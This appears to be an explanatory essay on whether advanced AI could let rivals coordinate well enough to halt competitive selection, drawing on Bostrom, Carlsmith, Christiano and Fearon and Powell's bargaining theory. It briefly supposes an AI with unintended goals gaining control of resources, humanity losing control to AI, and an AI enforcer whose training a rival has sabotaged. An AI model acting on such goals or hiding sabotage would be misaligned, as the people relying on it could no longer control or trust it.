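# Whether advanced AI could enable coordination strong enough to halt competitive selection

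## Competitive selection and what would count as stopping it

Competitive selection is the process by which actors, practices or values that gain power faster come to dominate, whether or not anyone intends or prefers that result. The actors may be states, firms, religious movements or, in future, AI systems. For example, a firm that cuts a cost its rivals are reluctant to cut tends to take their customers, until the rivals either make the same cut or close. Philosophers and researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies make decisions about AI, disagree about whether people could ever control this process. Some think advanced AI could make that possible, because it might let rivals make and enforce agreements that they can't today. Others expect such agreements to put too much power in one place, or to come after competition has already determined which actors, practices and values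 dominate.

### How farming displaced foraging

Guive Assadi's main historical example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations brought farmers and foragers into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers then moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming.

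Early farmers were generally more malnourished and diseased than foragers, according to anthropological work by Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert that Assadi cites. The writer Jared Diamond called the transition to farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because no one chose the outcome. A band that understood the tradeoff and kept foraging would still have lost its land to neighbours who farmed. To refuse farming for good, foragers would have needed an agreement spanning whole continents, which they had no means of making with Stone Age technology.

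Some foragers on remote islands did escape, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, for as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them. That fits the view that competition drove the change elsewhere, but the evidence is weakened because isolation may also have kept out crops and the knowledge of how to grow them. Assadi is also cautious, calling the competitive account a plausible interpretation of the genetic evidence on how farming spread. The case shows that competition can push most of humanity into a way of life it would probably not have chosen, but not how often this happens.

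Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described how competition drives the adoption of technology in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology dictates the course of society, often say that a new technology merely opens a door. Dafoe agrees, but adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology while it is only a possibility, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

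Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition has shaped in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The standard is what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand if they could have steered deliberately. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied does not count if those actors might have bargained their way to it. An evolutionary future is also not necessarily bad. Assadi sees two ways such a future could become lasting. Technological progress might eventually stop, so that whatever practices were advantageous at that point stayed advantageous indefinitely. Or competition might change what actors want, so that any later chance to choose would fall to people or machines whose preferences had already been altered.

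### Survival, conduct and values

Competition can change which actors survive, what the surviving actors do, and what they come to value. These effects often occur together, but they need different remedies.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways to lose a competition. The losers may run out of resources and die out, which is the familiar case from biology, or they may live on, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks every year. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI-driven progress would bring, applies the same reasoning to countries. If a technology speeds up growth but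 is dangerous, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety get ahead, and so do countries with fewer scruples about the environment or the treatment of digital beings.

Competition can change how actors behave without eliminating any of them. The 2025 paper treats this as a separate effect, a race to the bottom in which the more conscientious actors lower their standards to keep up. The usual example is developers in a close race who cut corners on safety that they otherwise wouldn't. Dafoe (2020) argues more generally in *AI Governance* that wherever competitive performance trades off against something people value, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice what they value. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and non-monopolistic markets. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) adds the example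 of Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a hearing in the United States Congress, which included the answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Whether or not that was true, a government that accepted the argument would be giving up competitive markets for the sake of competing with China. Bostrom notes that actors who foresee defeat may drop a practice that puts them at a disadvantage well before any rival overtakes them, so the effects of selection can appear early.

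Values change more slowly and are harder to restore. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting among the things that give human life much of its meaning. People enjoy these things because enjoying them was adaptive in the past, but it may not remain so. In one of his scenarios, the fittest way of living is constant, repetitive work for tiny gains in output, and workers who enjoyed anything else would fall behind those who did not.

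The remedy depends on which of these changes has occurred. A government that weakened a privacy law under competitive pressure can restore it when the pressure lifts. A way of life is harder to revive once its last practitioners have died, and actors who have come to want what competition rewards will see nothing to repair. Late coordination can therefore undo some changes in conduct but leave the other changes in place, or even make them permanent.

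### Value erosion and the record of progress

Value erosion is the lasting loss of what people care about because competition penalises it. Assadi credits the term to Dafoe. An evolutionary future, which nobody chose, might still turn out well, whereas value erosion is by definition a loss. Assadi expects the two to overlap because fitness and goodness are different properties. They may be correlated, and selection produced much of the present world, which still contains much that is good. But only a perfect correlation would remove the worry, and he sees no reason to assume one. He leaves open how good or bad an unchosen future would be.

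Recent history seems to be evidence against the worry. Competition between firms has lowered the cost of a growing range of products, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts it, along with competition in science and culture, among the major forces behind human progress. Many practices also survive despite being a competitive disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and Assadi thinks they probably give up some economic advantage by doing so. Constitutions and religious traditions last for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit.

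Assadi gives two reasons why this slack may be temporary. First, people today live far above subsistence and can afford to pursue aims that do not pay, but that margin disappears if resources limit total wealth and populations keep growing. Second, technology has been changing so quickly that the conditions favouring one set of institutions have passed by the time it begins to outperform others. If change slowed, selection would have time to take full effect.

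Dafoe replies more specifically that life did not obviously improve after the Neolithic transition to farming. It did improve after the industrial revolution, but perhaps because machines made human labour more productive, and because states grew rich and strong by having educated, free and supportive citizens. On that account, competition happened to reward treating people well. AI could remove that reward if it replaced human labour more than it complemented it and if governments no longer needed their citizens' support. The reply depends on these predictions about the future economy, which the historical record cannot settle. Dafoe is also unsure whether slow value erosion is better or worse than fast erosion. A gradual loss leaves time to notice and respond, but it may never alarm enough people at once to produce a response.

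### Why digital minds could speed selection up

Selection needs variation and differences in how fast the variants multiply. Both develop slowly in humans. A couple can have roughly one child a year, and the child needs more than a decade to reach maturity. Most people also do not try to have as many descendants as they could. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires developed under older conditions and have not adjusted to present ones.

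Digital minds would lack these brakes. Bostrom's main example is the upload, a hypothetical computer emulation of a particular human brain made from a detailed scan. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. He says such a population could double in days or less. Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of upload doubles every ten days and a slightly more driven kind every nine. If they start in equal numbers, the second kind outnumbers the first by two to one after ninety days. An advantage that small would take many generations to show in a human population.

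This kind of growth also removes the surplus that protects costly practices today. An unchecked population grows exponentially, while even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would, on Bostrom's figures, gain resources only in proportion to the square of time. Population therefore eventually outgrows resources, however large the initial surplus. Average income then falls until the cost of making another copy stops further growth, and any mind that spends income on something other than competing is at risk.

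Editing minds would allow variation on demand. Biological evolution depends on useful mutations arising, whereas a digital mind or its owner could try a change, keep the version that earned more and copy it. Assadi expects uncontrolled competition to favour minds that are better at their jobs, and he notes that this could mean more joy in work or more fear of underperforming. Selection for output alone would not distinguish between them. Bostrom imagines uploads buying one mental function after another from specialised suppliers, because doing everything oneself would become an inefficient hobby. The result might be a rich and technically brilliant economy in which no one is conscious. He does not predict this, and he allows that bundles of abilities resembling a human mind might prove the most efficient.

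The same properties could also favor stability. Assadi points out that error correction could preserve complicated values far more faithfully than books do, that AI systems need not age or die, and that an operator could reset a system whose goals had drifted. Copying and editing would make either change or stability much easier to achieve than it is for humans. Whether change or stability follows depends on who decides what to copy, and on whether anyone who refuses to compete can keep enough resources for the refusal to matter.

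### A test for halting selection

Coordination halts competitive selection only if it removes the advantage of unwanted practices everywhere, lasts, and distinguishes unwanted competition from the kinds people choose to keep.

"Everywhere" means wherever a rival could use the practice to gain power over the rest. If all the foragers in one valley had sworn never to farm, farmers from the next valley would have taken their land, and the oath would have hastened their defeat. An agreement between two leading states fails in the same way if a third state can ignore it and overtake them. This part of the test concerns the advantage a practice gives, so a total ban is not always necessary. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that taxing a harmful but productive way of living and subsidising a better one could be cheaper than prohibition.

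The requirement that coordination last is hard to meet because the relevant future is long. Assadi observes that a world government could last a million years before breaking up into rival states, and still have governed for only a small part of the time left in which Earth can support life. Selection resumes when shorter arrangements end, but they can still be well worth having because they provide time and may prevent a catastrophe while they last.

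The last part of the test rules out stopping selection by abolishing all rivalry. For Assadi, a future can include businesses competing for customers and politicians competing for votes without being evolutionary, as long as someone set up the contest deliberately and for a purpose. An authority that suppressed markets, elections and scientific disagreement might stop selection in the crude sense but destroy much of what people hoped to protect. Allowing designed competition while stopping the evolutionary kind requires knowledge as well as power, since a practice that looks harmless now may have large effects over centuries. Assadi grants that humanity may never know enough to do this, and he confines his argument to whether coordination is possible.

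Four proposals are meant to meet some or all of this test. The first is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. That power could be a government, a stable alliance, a machine or even a shared moral code able to enforce itself. The second is an enforceable treaty, which would leave rivals in existence but hold them to common limits despite the commitment problem, which is that a party cannot bind its future self. The third is AI-assisted verification, which would let each party check that the others comply, ideally without exposing the secrets that make parties reluctant to accept inspection. The fourth is merged AI agents, where rival AI systems would be replaced by a joint successor that they build together to carry out a compromise between their goals.

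The main objection about power is that an arrangement strong enough to restrain everyone could also be used to oppress people, and Bostrom himself warns that creating a singleton may increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. Another objection is that the necessary tools may appear only after competition has decided who holds power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises this concern, arguing that agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them begins before AI progress accelerates.

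## Arguments about what coordination can and cannot fix

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom introduced the argument that only a singleton could control competitive selection in his 2004 paper on human evolution. He was arguing against the view that evolution will keep producing good things because it has already produced consciousness, language and longer lives. That record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still see an unbroken run of success in their own past, because the other planets would have no observers.

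Bostrom describes two scenarios of undesirable evolution. In one, uploads outsource their minds until no one is conscious, and in the other, workers do nothing but work. Wealth and complexity keep growing in both. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and still enjoy things for their own sake. These agents lose in both scenarios because the resources they devote to friendship or music do not make them more productive, while their rivals put everything into output and copying. Even if the rivals begin as a small minority, their share grows until they dominate.

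Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive as displays of fitness, like the peacock's tail. Many such displays evolved to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves would not need to do, and a mind could prove its qualities with less effort if an auditor could inspect it directly.

If evolution leads this way by default, he sees only two remedies. Society could prevent agents that care only about fitness from arising, or it could change the rewards so that eudaemonic agents do well. He rejects prevention as the main strategy. Error-checking can stop random copying mistakes, but new traits also emerge from learning, enhancement and unexpected combinations of modules, and only a society that stopped changing could rule these out. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they benefited, and he sees no ethical way to remove them from the population.

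The remaining option is to change the rewards through taxes and subsidies. Markets would probably not do this on their own. Powerful rivals might rob the eudaemonic agents or manipulate the law against them, and the agents' values might drift over time. Even if a million people wanted such agents to exist in the far future, each would leave it to the others to pay for preserving them.

A single country could adopt the right taxes, but they would lower its output. Countries without them would grow faster, and selection would resume between countries instead of within them. A singleton could accept the lower output because it has no outside competitors. Bostrom also considers whether agents could reach safety through war. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side and be permanently secure. But the winning alliance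 would itself be a singleton, and building one through war would be destructive and risky.

Bostrom's conclusion is conditional, since he says there is no strong reason either for or against thinking that the bad scenarios are the default. The arrangements he counts as singletons also differ in their danger of tyranny. His argument assumes that eudaemonic agents spend resources on what they value all along. Agents patient enough to compete first and spend on what they value later would not fall behind in the way he describes.

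### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could use its monopoly on force to forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want. Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same by agreement. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who divided their waters into numbered spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. A strong defensive advantage, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, would let communities ignore their competitors. Bostrom would call a stable enough alliance a singleton, so Assadi's addition is the defensive advantage, which requires no agreement.

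None of the three guarantees a chosen future. A world government might never try to steer, or might not know how. But Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could escape an evolutionary future without at least one of them. Anyone who thinks escape would then be impossible can calculate a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

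Assadi gives no estimates, but suppose someone sees a 70% chance that no lasting world government will form. If none does, they see a 60% chance that strong multilateral coordination will also be missing, and if both are missing, a 50% chance that defence will have no strong advantage. The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so they should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. To get below 1% without changing the first two numbers, they would have to be almost 98% sure of a strong defensive advantage. Assadi uses the formula to argue that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence about at least one quite specific feature of the far future.

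The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions are related. For example, the mistrust that prevents a world government might also make treaties fail, in which case the 60% should be higher.

The weak point is the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Moral views might converge enough that independent actors make the same choices without any agreement, or competition might happen to lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway. If the chance of an evolutionary future in those cases were only 50%, the 21% would shrink to 10.5%. The illustration also leaves out the possibility that some of the remaining 79% of cases, in which at least one condition holds, could still go wrong. If a fifth of them did, they would add 15.8 percentage points to the 10.5%, for a total of 26.3%. Without the assumption of certainty, then, the chance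 could be higher or lower than 21%. Assadi also notes that humanity might die out or lose control to AI systems before any of this matters. A 10% chance of that would reduce 21% to about 19%.

### Contests that a bargain could end

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the problem by what the competitors want. He first sets aside two other worries. He expects human labour to become uncompetitive once AI can do almost all work, but AI systems might compete on behalf of human values, much as a parent can hire a security guard without being any good at guarding. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that developers can make AI systems pursue whatever goals they choose, but good values could still lose out.

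One way is through negative-sum contests, which leave every participant worse off than under some available alternative. In an arms race, both sides build large arsenals although both would rather keep small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Carlsmith's larger example is a race to colonise space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models settlers who travel to new stars, build colonies and launch more settlers from them. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only the settlers with the highest sustainable average speed stay near the front. In Carlsmith's description of the race, the parties burn huge amounts of resources to go faster, though all would prefer to slow down and have more left.

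Nobody in this kind of contest wants the waste for its own sake, so a deal to slow down would benefit everyone. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make many such deals possible, if the parties can make credible commitments.

That may not stay true, because Hanson's result depends on selection, not on what the settlers want. Settlers who regret the waste and slow down disappear from the front, leaving those who care only about speed. After enough generations, there might be nobody at the front who would accept a deal. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also argues that what future colonists will be like depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

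How quickly this would happen depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on rapid settlement of the universe, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Settlers who cross very long distances in one trip would go through only a few. But the long-distance model the paper cites was not optimised for speed, so it may not describe settlers who are racing.

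### Competitors with nothing to gain from restraint

Carlsmith thinks the harder cases are failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any winning strategy and so suffer no disadvantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a case where an AI system with goals nobody intended controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He credits the researcher Jessica Taylor with an argument that humans should then expect to keep their 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each of the 100 contestants should expect one hundredth of the final influence.

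The symmetry holds only if each human group can do whatever the AI does. In Carlsmith's favorable case, a utilitarian competes with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Both need to gather resources first, so the utilitarian can do everything the AI does until it is time to use them. The two could also agree not to waste resources along the way, since each has plans for them.

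An agent with locust-like values wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which neither a utilitarian nor a paperclip-making machine would want to copy. It also has no reason to accept a deal to burn less, because it wants to burn. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard. Bargaining would not be entirely useless, since a locust that feared losing a war might agree to a border, but it could still burn everything on its own side.

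Locusts are the extreme case. Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values could be a handicap:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while their rivals do not.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, which he considers a small sample of the possible political systems.
- Good agents may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans.
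- Some agents may not care whether their successors share their values, and so save the expense of making sure.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- Agents who reflect less or take less care may move faster, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

Rivals who cheat may still prefer a world in which nobody cheats, so an enforceable agreement could help. Reckless agents might slow down if someone showed them their mistake. An agreement helps least when the rival wants the harmful outcome or doesn't care about what the good agent is trying to protect.

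Carlsmith admits that he makes the problem hard by choosing the competitor. No set of values could match every conceivable rival, and the search through possible competitors may never produce a locust. He also says that competitiveness is not a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. He still worries because selection may gradually favor more locust-like agents. Agents who begin to value power for its own sake may do slightly better than those who value it as a means, which would matter even if full locusts never existed.

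### What it would take to constrain them

If a competitor won't accept restraint, others have to stop it from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with locust-like values and limits on reproduction, space colonisation, technological progress and military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the Greek myth in which Cronus eats his children because of a prophecy that they will overthrow him.

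He is not sure that such control is possible. It would need great foresight, and selection happens at many levels at once, inside organisations as well as between them. It would also have to prevent bad changes in values while leaving room for learning and growth. Bostrom's worry about a frozen society also applies.

Even if control is possible, the people who create it may not get the kind they intended. Carlsmith warns of totalitarianism and of the more ordinary failings of guilds and monopolies, which protect themselves by keeping newcomers out. Despite these risks, he tentatively concludes that the best futures require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locust-like values.

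How much risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it might be less bleak than the name suggests. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit rivals, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and if consciousness comes with any sufficiently reflective mind, they would be conscious too. He suggests that people might have mixed feelings about such a world, as they do about nature today. But he also thinks it could be extremely bad, and that this is likely enough to rule out simply letting competition run.

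Constraint also applies only to the civilisation that adopts it. Assadi mentions the researcher Lukas Finnveden's point that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Carlsmith accepts that a civilisation that had restrained itself would lose to fully developed power-maximisers from elsewhere, or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them. He guesses that life is too rare for any such rivals to be within reach.

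### Whether defence is easier in space

If defence had such a strong advantage that locusts could not take what others held, good agents could live beside them, and much of this control would be unnecessary. One commenter on Carlsmith's published transcript put the chance that defence dominates in space at perhaps 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This assumes that no value is lost if defence dominates and that all of it is lost otherwise.

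It is doubtful that defence alone could halt competitive selection, because it protects only what somebody already holds. Bostrom argued in 2004 that even if property rights were perfectly enforced, faster colonisers would reach unclaimed resources first. Eudaemonic agents would keep what they had, but their share of all resources would shrink. To prevent this, they would have to win the race for unclaimed resources before relying on defence.

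The same commenter raised two further problems, either of which they thought could do as much damage as locusts. The first is vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that might let someone with few resources destroy everything, so safety would require policing everywhere. The second is a rush to launch space probes, which would put anyone who stopped to think first at a disadvantage.

Whether physics would favour defenders in space is also unsettled. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually give groups of galaxies a perfect defence by putting them permanently out of one another's reach, but this will take tens of billions of years. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, and their confidence plainly surprises him. Phil Torres, writing in Nautilus, argued from evolutionary biology and international relations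 theory that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls his picture of conflict in space "largely flawed and unpersuasive". All of these are judgements about technology that does not exist.

### Whether values can be shielded from competition

Another reply is that competing hard may not require particular values. If digital minds could keep their goals fixed, they could compete as hard and as long as necessary without giving up those goals. The initial mix of values would then matter far more than any later selection.

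Assadi describes a version of this in which groups compete successfully for a while, then turn to what they value once they are safe. The groups would need patience, since they might have to give up present consumption for benefits very far in the future. They would also need to reach a point where they are safe, which again raises the question of defence.

Keeping values fixed probably also puts an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that cares about its successors' values has to check them, and may have to reject a promising new design because it can't predict what values it will develop. Bostrom suggests one precaution, a pact in which an agent authorises trusted others to reverse changes to its mind if it would not have approved of them beforehand. Such a pact might work well, but it still slows the agent down compared with a rival that accepts any powerful successor.

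Distance makes checking harder. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points out in a talk from December 2025 that a mind spread between stars would need years to complete a single thought, so it would have to send out successors that act alone. How far it could extend its values would depend on how reliably it could align those successors and how fast they drifted afterwards. Values might therefore be well protected within a single star system but much less so across a galaxy, where the race to settle takes place.

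### Whether competition produces good values by itself

In a talk published on his blog in January 2026, Millidge mainly questioned whether harsh competition destroys values in the first place. Plankton compete severely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single best plankton has replaced the others. One reason is that other species gain by specialising against a very successful one, which shrinks its advantage. Organisms also have limited energy and can't excel at everything, so they specialise, and each new species creates openings for more.

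Millidge makes a similar argument about human values. Humans evolved under strong competition, and cooperative groups beat individuals who fought alone. Affection holds such groups together, anger leads members to punish people who break the rules, and play encourages exploration. On this account, competition created many of the values that people now fear it will destroy. Millidge also sees less value in slack than most writers on the subject do. He argues that when selection relaxes, traits tend to drift at random, and few of the resulting changes are good.

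Millidge argues that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. There must be many agents of roughly equal power who gain from dealing with each other and can communicate and remember who cheated. They must also lack the computing power to work out each time whether cheating would benefit them, because a rule such as "do not steal" is useful mainly to agents who can't calculate every case. AI systems might not meet several of these conditions. Some could become far more powerful than the rest, some could be clever enough to need no rules, and others might merge instead of trading. Millidge also expects the world to drift towards a singleton, because a singleton, once formed, is likely to last.

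When the transcript appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, several readers doubted that the cooperation would include humans. One compared the result to a world populated only by corporations, which can make agreements and maintain a reputation but have no value in themselves. Bostrom had used the same comparison in 2004. Another reader distinguished strategic allies, who help only while it benefits them and then turn on their partners, from friends, who value the other person directly. Competition might produce plenty of strategic allies but no friends. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species, which lack the power to bargain.

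A commenter in the thread, apparently Millidge, concedes much of this, writing that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but does not do so always or systematically, and that the cooperation it produces need not involve humans. This claim is much weaker than the one the talk seemed to make, but it still counts against the assumption that an evolutionary future must be worthless. It also gives some reason to think that competition among many AI systems of similar strength would be better than competition among a few very unequal ones. But humans would be the weaker party in either case, and competition itself may remove the equality of power that Millidge's argument depends on.

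## Bargaining theory on why rivals cannot bind themselves

Carlsmith's optimism about ending wasteful contests depends on rivals being able to make credible commitments. Political scientists have studied why rivals often can't, mainly by asking why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Their answers also apply to arms races and other contests in which anyone who holds back has to trust the others to do the same.

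### Why rational states should rarely fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that war is wasteful even for the winner. Two states could instead divide what they dispute roughly in line with their chances of winning, and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both. The width of this range, 20, equals the total cost of the war. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs to A and B are c_A and c_B (as fractions of the prize), both sides do at least as well as they would in a war when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. A higher p shifts this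 range in A's favor but does not eliminate it.

The result assumes that neither state enjoys fighting for its own sake, that neither prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a fair share, and that they can divide the prize. Something like a throne seems hard to divide, but states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue against another. Fearon adds that Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

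A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. A and B could draw lots at 60:40 odds, which would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B without any fighting. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 30 from going to war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) therefore treats disputes over indivisible prizes as commitment problems.

### Secrets and bluffs

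States can fail to reach a good bargain because each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 70, and no split can satisfy both. Talking does not easily resolve this, because a weak state gains by pretending to be strong. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of its strength by announcing it. Explaining how it planned to win would have been more convincing, but would also have made the plan less likely to work.

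It is not clear how often secrets about military strength cause wars. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that the opponent was stronger than they had thought, although rational leaders should sometimes reason this way. He suggested that ordinary errors of judgement may matter more.

Better information can also make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more certain of Hitler's aims and so more certain that it could not accept them. He also cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, in which after a few years the fighters usually understand each other's abilities well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. AI that only improved intelligence and forecasting would probably not have ended many of these wars.

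### How a shift in power breaks agreements

Even states that know everything about each other may be unable to keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

A large advantage from striking first puts states in the same position. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if B does, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the disputed good. A will attack unless it gets at least 65% of the good, and B will attack if A gets more than 55%, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived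 at peace with the same weapons until then.

He thinks preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, is more common. Suppose that in the original example A's chance of winning will soon rise from 60% to 90%, and that the two sides will divide the prize only after the rise. War will then be worth 80 to A, so B can expect at most 20 from a peaceful settlement, but it can get 30 by fighting now. A might promise B 35, which would leave both better off than war, but A would do better by breaking the promise once it was stronger. B knows this, so it fights unless something can bind A.

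In this example, B fights now to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A. B may not expect A to attack later, and neither side is misinformed or unusually aggressive.

Powell shows that this happens when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could get by fighting. If M_A and M_B are the values of war to A and B, war breaks out when:

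M_A (later) − M_A (now) > total prize − [M_A (now) + M_B (now)]

In the example, the left side is 80 − 50 = 30 and the right side is 100 − 80 = 20. If A's chance rose only to 75%, the left side would be 15. B could then get as much as 35 by waiting, and peace would be possible. Powell's full version also discounts future payoffs.

A could give B part of the prize before the shift. If half of the prize were available early, A could give B all 50. B could then expect up to 15 of the rest, for a total of up to 65, and would have no reason to fight. If only 5 were available early, B could get at most 24.5 in total, less than the 30 from war. Early transfers therefore help little when almost all of the value lies in the future, as it would in a contest over the long-term use of space.

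Powell argues that first-strike advantages work in the same way, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike, and that concessions that change the balance of power do too. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939 partly because it believed he would use them to demand more, and the refusal led to war. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which states dividing territory never fight as long as each small transfer changes their chances of winning only slightly. Agreement can fail if one transfer, such as a mountain pass, changes those chances sharply. If the same holds for AI, rivals should find a gradual advantage easier to bargain over than a sudden breakthrough.

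A rising state can sometimes remove the danger by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, as an example. Russia had no convincing way to do this before 1914. German leaders feared its growing army, and a Russian promise of future restraint in the Balkans would have been impossible to enforce. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. He uses such cases to show that commitment problems are plausible causes of war, but the cases do not show how common these problems are.

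Powell also describes a separate cause of war, the cost of deterring an enemy indefinitely. Suppose B has a peaceful share of 40 but must spend 12 on weapons over the years to keep it. That leaves 28, less than the 30 it expects from a war that would settle the dispute. An agreement that made the weapons unnecessary would remove this reason to fight and free the money for things people value more.

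### AI as the missing enforcer

Inside a country, people can trust contracts with strangers because courts and police enforce them. States have no such authority above them. Some have created one by federating, but the great powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to restrain them all.

Advanced AI might fill this gap. Rivals could put weapons under the control of an AI system that follows agreed rules and punishes whoever breaks them. Human institutions change as their members leave or die, but an AI system might keep the same rules indefinitely. Such a system might also solve the problem of secrets. If one had existed in 1904, Japan could have shared its war plans with the system, which could then have told Russia the likely result of a war without revealing them.

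In the preventive war example, the enforcer could hold A to a share of 60 even after A's chance of winning rose to 90%. A would agree to this beforehand because the alternative is an immediate war, which is worth only 50 to it. But A agrees only because B can still attack. If A could grow in secret, or if no attack by B was likely to work, A could wait and get 80 or more.

Small agreements of this kind might grow into a permanent settlement. If everyone prefers an enforced peace to open rivalry, they should also prefer to give up their weapons for good, since otherwise someone could challenge the settlement later. But parties may want a time limit because they do not know what they are giving up, according to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals made before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual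 work at least as well as people. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. Time limits make agreements easier to sign, but they give each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the agreement expires.

An AI-made settlement would also have to meet three conditions:

- **The AI systems must be free to bargain.** A ban on bargaining by AI systems would not necessarily prevent a deal, because leaders could negotiate directly. A country that had already used AI to bind itself against any deal would be a more serious obstacle.
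- **The parties must be able to check the deal.** They could inspect the enforcer's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, but this would not by itself show what it will do. One side might have sabotaged its training, and any tool for detecting sabotage would also need checking.
- **Leaders must trust the AI systems.** This may become easier as armies and economies come to depend on AI, because leaders will already rely on AI advice. But an adviser built by one's own side is easier to trust than an enforcer built together with a rival.

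The checks do not have to be perfect. Suppose a deal gives A 60 and B 40, and a side that the enforcer betrays gets nothing. A expects 50 from war, so it should accept up to a one-in-six chance of betrayal. B expects 30 and should accept up to one in four. The less each side loses by fighting, the more reliable the enforcer has to be. If each side lost only 5, A would expect 55 from war and should accept at most a one-in-twelve chance.

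Handing over the weapons could be dangerous even if both sides trusted the enforcer. If one side disarmed faster than the other, power could shift suddenly in the way that makes agreements fail in Powell's account. The two sides would probably have to disarm in small, matched steps.

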